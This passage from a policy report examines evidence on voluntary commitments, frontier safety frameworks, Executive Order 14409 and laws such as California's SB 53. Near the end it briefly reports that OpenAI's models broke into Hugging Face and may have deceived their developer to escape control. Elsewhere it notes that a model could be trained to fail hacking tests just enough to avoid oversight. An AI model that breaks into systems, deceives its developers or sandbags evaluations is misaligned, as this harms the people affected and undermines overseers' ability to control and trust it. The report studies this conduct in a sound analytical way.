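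- The fifth group read about California's new privacy law.

The table compares each group with the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the managers and their companies. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Managers read about | Importance of AI safety (probit coefficient) | Business processes in which they would use AI | Share of AI budget for strategy |
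|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI law | +0.24 | −0.55 | +3.0 points |
| Their industry's regulator | +0.30 | −0.39† | +2.2 points† |
| Existing law | +0.25 | −0.62 | +2.7 points† |
| A privacy law | +0.19 | −0.44 | +0.4 points† |

All four texts made managers rate safety as slightly more important. A coefficient of 0.30 means that a typical manager in that group rated safety about as highly as someone at the 62nd percentile of the comparison group, and a coefficient of 0.19 corresponds to the 58th percentile.

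The managers were probably not just repeating words they had read. The comparison group had also read about safety, and managers who read about the general law did not rate bias and discrimination as clearly more important, though the text mentioned both. But the survey took only about seven minutes, so it can't show whether their concern about safety lasted until they next set a budget.

The managers also planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes, such as hiring or customer service, the following year. That is about 16 percent of the average of 3.4. The reminder about existing law reduced planned use at least as much, although the law had not changed. Some of the apparent effect of a new rule may therefore come from managers thinking about lawsuits.

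Lee and colleagues conclude that rules for a particular industry discourage the use of AI less than a general law does. Their figures are too imprecise to show this, because the two estimates differ by 0.17 processes and each has a standard error of about 0.25. The group that read about its industry's regulator also mixes people who read a strict proposal for health care with people who read a lenient one for transport.

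The FDA text comes closest to describing an approval regime. Health care managers who read it rated safety as clearly more important, and planned to use AI in only about 3 percent fewer processes. This small drop is weak evidence in favor of approval regimes, because only around a hundred managers read the text and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 20 percent fall to a 16 percent rise.

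None of the texts clearly changed the total amount managers would spend on AI. Lee and colleagues suspected that some managers had given their budgets in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, which makes those answers hard to use. How managers divided the budget is more informative. Those who read about the general law gave 3 percentage points more of it to developing an AI strategy, compared with an average of about 15 percent, and mostly gave less to staff training and buying software.

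This can't be counted as safety investment, because the survey defined the category as developing an AI strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy, which could include preventing accidents but also legal compliance or marketing. None of the six budget categories was for safety. Transport managers also gave strategy a share about 7 points higher than their comparison group did, whichever legal text they read, even the one promising fewer regulatory barriers. The comparison group had only about 45 people, so its answers may have been unusually low by chance.

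The survey measured what managers intended to do and did not track what they did afterwards. A manager can rate safety as "very important" without giving anything up, whereas delaying a product loses sales. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges this limit. It also suggests that a rule could slow innovation at companies that use AI while encouraging it at companies that produce it.

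The managers were deciding whether to use AI in a hospital or a shop, not how long to test a frontier model. The drop in planned use came mainly from companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue, which have little in common with frontier developers. The survey also took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when few managers had any experience of general-purpose AI. The survey is reasonable evidence that information about the law can get managers to think about safety, but it is very little help in predicting what a frontier developer would spend on it.

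### A race game played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people according to their choices instead of asking about their intentions. Safe development advanced 1 step per round and unsafe development 1.5, as in the earlier race models, which Han had also worked on.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

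Unsafe development also earned more points in each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But it put players who won or tied at risk of a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

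Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent. But from the second round on, players chose unsafe development about equally often, 55.8 percent of the time with the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent with the 90 percent maximum. The experiment was too small to rule out a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction. Players' willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured by having them choose among six gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

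The rules of the game may partly explain why the higher maximum made no difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and the rival always develops safely. A player's expected points are then:

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe round | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

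A player needs only one unsafe round to get half a step ahead of a careful rival and win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one round brings only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. As the maximum rises, constant unsafe development becomes a terrible plan, but a single unsafe round against a careful rival remains a good one.

The 10 percent group provides weak evidence that risk matters at lower levels. Its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the other two groups. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and they ran the three risk levels at different times. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality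 and other personal characteristics.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the registered prediction failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. These analyses are exploratory, so they are better for suggesting ideas than for confirming them. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. For a player whose own last move was safe and who was at the average position in the race, which is practically level, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one (the regression coefficient is 0.64, and e^0.64 is about 1.9). A player with an even chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe move by the rival would therefore choose it about 65 percent of the time after an unsafe one.

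This pattern doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because part of it may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway. In a second regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, the odds of unsafe development were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. That result is significant only in the regression that accounts for players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe development, according to the regression estimate.

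Players who were behind also had a simpler reason to develop unsafely. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect at least 1.4 extra points per round at no risk. A real developer that is losing a race can still suffer a setback, because its system can cause an accident.

### What the game suggests about penalties

The setback resembles a penalty for a developer's own carelessness. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect while the rival and the prize stayed the same. A government that keeps raising penalties might likewise see little effect if each developer still expects its competitors to hurry.

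But the experiment is a poor test of whether penalties work in general, because every group faced some risk and there was no group without a penalty for comparison. The way a penalty is calculated may also matter more than its maximum. If a single unsafe round had brought the full 60 percent risk, overtaking a careful rival by half a step would have been worth about 44 points, less than the 59 from always developing safely. A regulator that reliably punished the first breach would therefore give players quite different incentives from a risk of a setback that grows with each unsafe round.

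Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation. They may well be right, but they didn't test this. Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the results don't show whether people would have been more careful alone or with less to win.

The game had no regulator because it was designed to isolate the effect of private risk. Changing the level of monitoring or adding fines as well would have required more groups to separate the effects. The researchers leave monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments. The game therefore provides no direct evidence on whether a government's request, or its threat to pass a law, makes developers more careful.

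The game also simplified real AI development in other ways that matter. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the case for government involvement depends largely on harm to other people. Participants saw every move their rival made, which real developers can't do. They were individuals playing for a £2 prize in a 20-minute session, without a board, lawyers or a reputation to protect. The experiment shows that people can keep taking large risks to themselves in a race even when the rules state those risks, but how far companies behave the same way is unknown.

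### What the public prefers

A government's threat to legislate is more believable if voters want the law. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 to test what people want from AI rules. They registered their main predictions in advance.

Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, had rules written by either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

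Proposals were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if they aimed for safety instead of innovation. Having governments write the rules added only about 3 points, as did applying the rules internationally. The safety effect was similar in all three areas, from about 12 points for policing to 14 for warfare.

The 12.5-point figure understates how often people preferred safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When one proposal aimed for safety and the other for innovation, people chose the safety one about 61 percent of the time.

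The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Only about 61 percent of participants passed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions, but the results were similar among those who did.

Like the managers, the people surveyed gave up nothing by choosing safety, which limits what their answers can show. No proposal included a drawback such as a year's delay to a medicine or a higher price for a useful program, so the survey doesn't measure how long a delay the public would tolerate. It also had no question about whether developers should have to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it.

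Public support doesn't automatically produce a law. Americans were among those who most clearly preferred safety, yet Lundgren and Tallberg describe the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, as the least consistent with what the public wants. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation. The safety effect was about 8.5 points smaller among them than among people with none of these advantages. If politicians listen mainly to that group, developers may have less to fear from public opinion than one would expect from the overall figures.

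## What developers did when governments only asked

Governments have also made requests directly to frontier developers, and three of these are documented well enough to examine. The White House collected promises from AI companies in 2023, and companies made more at the Seoul summit in 2024. In June 2026, President Donald Trump invited developers to let the US government examine new models before release. None of the three requests carried a legal penalty for refusing.

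### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. The last two promises were to research risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

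In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

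The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half. Protecting weights matters because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's supervision. But companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and some signatories largely don't develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect.

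A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight promises, the one about public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero on security if it published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so the scores measure disclosure, which each company controlled by deciding what to publish.

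The study can't show what the promises caused, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. One of its search queries covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first promises. OpenAI, for example, had already brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

Early signatories tended to score higher, but they include the largest developers, which probably already had more safety staff. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each promise, perhaps six months after making it, partly to show whether they changed anything.

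### The Seoul frameworks of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft for the Paris summit, then missed its own May deadline and published the final version in August 2025. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China were among the eight that had published no framework.

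The dates are some of the best evidence that a request made a difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had written their frameworks before the Seoul summit, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. Three large companies are unlikely to have chosen that timing independently. They might have written frameworks anyway, but the summit very probably affected when they did.

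The safety frameworks that developers published were mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The table compares the median with the score a company would get by copying the best promise from the 12 documents on each criterion.

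| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best promises |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring the risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

Low scores are partly to be expected, because nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. That excuse is much weaker for the first row of the table, because a company can appoint an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. Still, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

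The frameworks were also vague about the hardest decisions. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" that outsiders can't measure. Several companies judged their risk relative to their competitors', so if every developer became less careful, each could still claim to meet its standard. Some companies weakened their promises when they revised the documents.

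The framework criteria are much more demanding than the ones Wang and colleagues used to score the White House promises. Wang and colleagues often gave a point for having done something at all, such as any outside red-teaming, while the framework criteria require a company to explain in advance what it will do and who will check. So the fall from an average of 53 percent for the White House promises to a median of 18 percent here doesn't mean that companies became less careful.

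### The review offered in June 2026

By May 2026, five developers had agreed to let the federal government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements dated from 2024. The Next Web reported that a draft executive order would have required a 90-day review before release. Trump cancelled the signing on May 21 because he worried the order would reduce America's lead in AI, and signed a much weaker one on June 2.

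Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose the partners together.

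The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. Officials may have the model for less than 30 days, and the order contains no procedure for cases where they find something dangerous. The order also expressly rules out using this part of it to require a licence or any other permission for new models.

After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, decides which models are covered. The decision depends on a classified test of a model's hacking skills. A model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would apparently not be covered.

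The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the tests be checked by government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since there are none.

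### Why the framework stayed secret

Officials had until August 1 to work out the details with developers. They met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House met with industry about the result. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only companies taking part would receive the details.

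CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The White House had finished the document but chose not to publish it. By then, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. On October 30, it cited legal exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations.

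The government has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to fail just enough to avoid being covered. It seems to have a weaker case for withholding which companies take part and what legal authority it relies on, both of which Protect Democracy requested.

### What is known about participation

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the August meeting, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Google also attended, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement. But Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers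 out of its conversations.

Developers can agree to an arrangement without handing over a model. The public doesn't know which models developers have submitted under the framework, how long officials kept them, whether any developer refused, or whether a review led anyone to change a model.

The clearest case of a developer giving something up came before the framework existed. In late June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved partners, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

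OpenAI's delay is stronger evidence than a published framework, because the company gave up sales for a time, apparently because the administration asked. It doesn't show that the delay made anyone safer. It is also only one company and one model, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to start cautiously.

OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. It suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may treat a request more like an instruction.

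### How the three requests compare

| | White House promises, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Eight broad promises | One document by a fixed date, with most of its content left to the company | Up to 30 days of access, for models above a secret threshold |
| Monitoring | None | Anyone can read the frameworks, but there was no official check on whether companies followed them | Officials can test the model itself, but the public can't see the terms or results |
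| Consequence of refusing | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | No penalty in the order, but possible displeasure from a government with other powers |

Precise promises were easier to check. In February 2025, anyone could see which companies had published a framework, but there was no clear point at which a company had failed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", as the 2023 White House text put it. The promises that companies signed in July 2023 also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so none would have applied to a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. In September 2023, the White House extended the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

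The executive order has one major advantage for monitoring, because officials can run their own tests instead of reading what a company has written about itself. The value of these tests depends on who runs them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. Nobody outside the government could repeat Wang and colleagues' study for the order, because the list of who signed up is secret.

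In the models described earlier, the threat of a law gave companies their reason to cooperate. The order may have weakened that threat by ruling out compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### The case for asking first

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a voluntary measure. Officials finished the 2026 framework in 60 days. A modest arrangement now may do more good than a strict law passed three model generations later.

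Critics of voluntary promises could easily use Wang and colleagues' scores, but the same paper also gives reasons to value such promises. Companies can try different ways of keeping a promise, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and follow the same approach in countries with different laws. The promises that the Biden administration collected in 2023 also remained in place after Trump took office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

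A request can serve as a trial for a law. Safety frameworks are the best example. A few companies invented them, the Seoul signatories promised to write them, and the European Union and California then built them into their rules. Legislators could read a dozen real frameworks before deciding what to require. One company's promise to hire outside auditors also makes it harder for others to argue that doing so is impractical.

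This argument requires the trial to be public, though. Legislators can't learn much from the review under Executive Order 14409 if they can't read its terms or findings. The coalition that wrote to the White House wanted Congress to be involved, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The coalition also feared that secrecy would entrench the largest developers, because they know the rules while open-source companies have to guess.

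The older criticism of voluntary measures is that they let companies look responsible without doing much. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do it in a way nobody can verify. Meanwhile, its signature leads the public to think somebody is dealing with the problem. Even a sincere company may struggle if a measure works only when many others take part. A hidden mark identifying AI-generated images, for instance, is much less useful if half the industry leaves it out.

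Secret requests draw nearly the opposite complaint, that they give officials too much power. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, without legislation. The order's text gives it no such power, but Altman's description of the GPT-5.6 release suggests that officials were choosing customers in practice. A company would struggle to appeal such a choice because the decision is officially its own.

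The administration kept to voluntary measures in the autumn. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September 2026. Most of the Seoul frameworks lacked internal audit, among other things, so the accord at least addresses a real gap. Its terms are only "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*), so a company that neglects its audits will face no more legal penalty than one that broke its 2023 promises.

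## What developers did when disclosure became law

On January 1, 2026, California began requiring the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union had already included frameworks in the rules for its AI Act. A developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined, which was not true of the promises companies made to the White House or in Seoul.

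### What the laws require

SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

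With each new model, these companies must also publish a report that includes the release date, intended uses and summaries of the company's tests for catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin (2025), another law firm. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review). The law also protects employees who report dangers.

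New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, which they did in March 2026. Companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office can write more detailed rules.

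The Illinois law, SB 315, copies much of California's but adds a yearly audit by an independent outside auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires such an audit.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Most of the big developers use the Code of Practice to show that they comply, though Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Signatories must keep a safety framework, reassess it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must also explain in a changelog how and why the framework changed.

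| Law | In force | Main companies covered | Largest penalty | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
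| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Developers have so far had to obey only California's of the three state laws, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them for only a few months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that developers might still treat the state laws as a single national rule because they offer the same models everywhere.

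### Rules that companies write for themselves

None of the state laws sets a minimum safety standard. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill prescribes no particular standards, and developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In his summary, a developer has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

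Making such a plan binding could help or hurt. A company that would once have quietly skipped a promised test now has a legal reason to run it. But it also has a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can hold it to every precise sentence in the plan. A promise of "appropriate" testing, for example, is much harder to break than a promise of ten weeks of testing.

The Californian penalty is also small for companies of this size. In the invented example at the start, an extra month of testing cost a developer $10 million. A developer that promised this test in its framework and then skipped it would save $10 million and risk a $1 million fine. That fine alone would not make the promise worth keeping, although a court might find several violations and the publicity could do more damage than the fine. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600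 million.

Besides holding companies to their own commitments, the EU's AI Act requires them to reduce the risks they find, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But signatories of the Code still write their own frameworks and decide much of what goes into them, including how much risk they will accept.

### How the frameworks changed

If companies can rewrite the rules they have to follow, their changes deserve as much attention as the rules. For *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones, across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

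A change counted as material if it altered how a commitment binds the company, for example by turning "must" into "may", raising the danger level that triggers a safeguard, or dropping the consequence of a failed test. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally referred to "substantially accelerating" progress from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as an illustration. The new version refers only to "historical rates". Outsiders would find it much harder to show that a model had crossed the new threshold, yet the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

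The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57. If new commitments are included, about 48 percent of all changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The study also gives every change the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause development counts the same as narrowing a promise to consult experts. Some of the weakened promises may have been unworkable. The study is good evidence that developers often loosen their promises, but it can't show that frameworks became weaker overall.

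### What companies told their readers

Zhu also checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. Suppose a company stops promising to test its models for hacking skills every six months. If the company states this in its changelog, the change is announced. If it writes only that it "updated its testing schedule", the change is partly announced, because readers know where to look but not what happened. If it doesn't mention testing in the changelog at all, the change is silent.

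The strict measure counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient measure doesn't. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account of some kind, and these contained 392 material changes:

| How the company reported the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partly announced | 134 | 34% |
| Not mentioned | 118 | 30% |

Companies therefore failed to announce 64 percent of changes under the strict measure and 30 percent under the lenient one. Under the strict measure, they failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they added.

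Both rates would be lower if the study had included all of Anthropic's revisions. Zhu left five of them out of the totals because Anthropic had published redlines, marked-up copies that show readers every change. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, version 3.0, and its account of that revision left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced by the strict measure.

The rates also depend heavily on coding done by AI. Claude, a model made by one of the 12 companies in the study, did the first round. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Further rounds of checking, again with Claude models, moved 84 changes, about a fifth of the 392, from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate therefore depends a great deal on how a reader separates those two categories.

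The strict rate is steadier because it treats those two categories alike. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent under the study's own coding. But all the coders except Zhu were versions of Claude, so they might share the same mistakes. Zhu has released the materials so that others can repeat the coding.

### Before and after January 2026

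Of the eight revisions with an account, three came out before SB 53 took effect and five came out afterwards. The strict rate rose from 60 percent before to 67 percent after. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78 to 72 percent, counting xAI's revisions too.

Neither difference shows what the law did. The revisions from 2026 include three companies, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, with no earlier revision in the comparison. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI appear on both sides of the date, and the published counts for these three point in different directions:

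| Company | Weakening share before | Weakening share after | Strict rate before | Strict rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 93% | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 71% | 38% | 75% | 48% |
| xAI | about 60% | 71% | No account | No account |

Anthropic's revisions became more one-sided and less well explained, while Google DeepMind's improved on both counts. If the law had strongly affected every developer, the two companies' revisions should have changed in the same direction.

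January 1 isn't a clean dividing line either, because companies had time to adjust their frameworks early. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the European Code was available two months before that. Other pressures also changed, and competition could account for much of Anthropic's version 3.0 revision even if no legislature had acted. In its account of the revision, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened promises that bound it alone, which fits its public position that it would pause only if its rivals did.

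There is better evidence that the laws changed the paperwork. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic began publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It promises to justify any material update within 30 days, in nearly the same words as the law. The timing makes coincidence unlikely, as it did for the frameworks that appeared just before the Paris summit. But Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Anthropic also moved promises about security audits into the compliance framework without saying so in its account of the main framework.

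The duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have affected every company. xAI published a new framework in June 2026 with 44 material changes and didn't explain them. The study doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification".

Model reports are harder to compare over time. The big developers were already publishing safety reports with their main models before the law required it, so a count of reports would show little. A useful comparison would score the same companies' reports on similar models and look at what they disclosed about failed tests. Incident reports can't be compared yet, because the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first yearly summary until January 2027. That summary will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

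### The incident that fell outside the law

The reporting duty had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

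*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how this could happen. California, New York and Illinois define the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's models may have deceived their developer in this way outside such a test, but it is doubtful that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

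A government would therefore often need to know how dangerous an incident was before it could demand the report meant to provide that information. Even a required report can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials would not learn from this how long OpenAI took to notice the attack or whether it had missed earlier warnings.

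OpenAI let outside investigators in, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits, which Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

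### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company hadn't put them in place.

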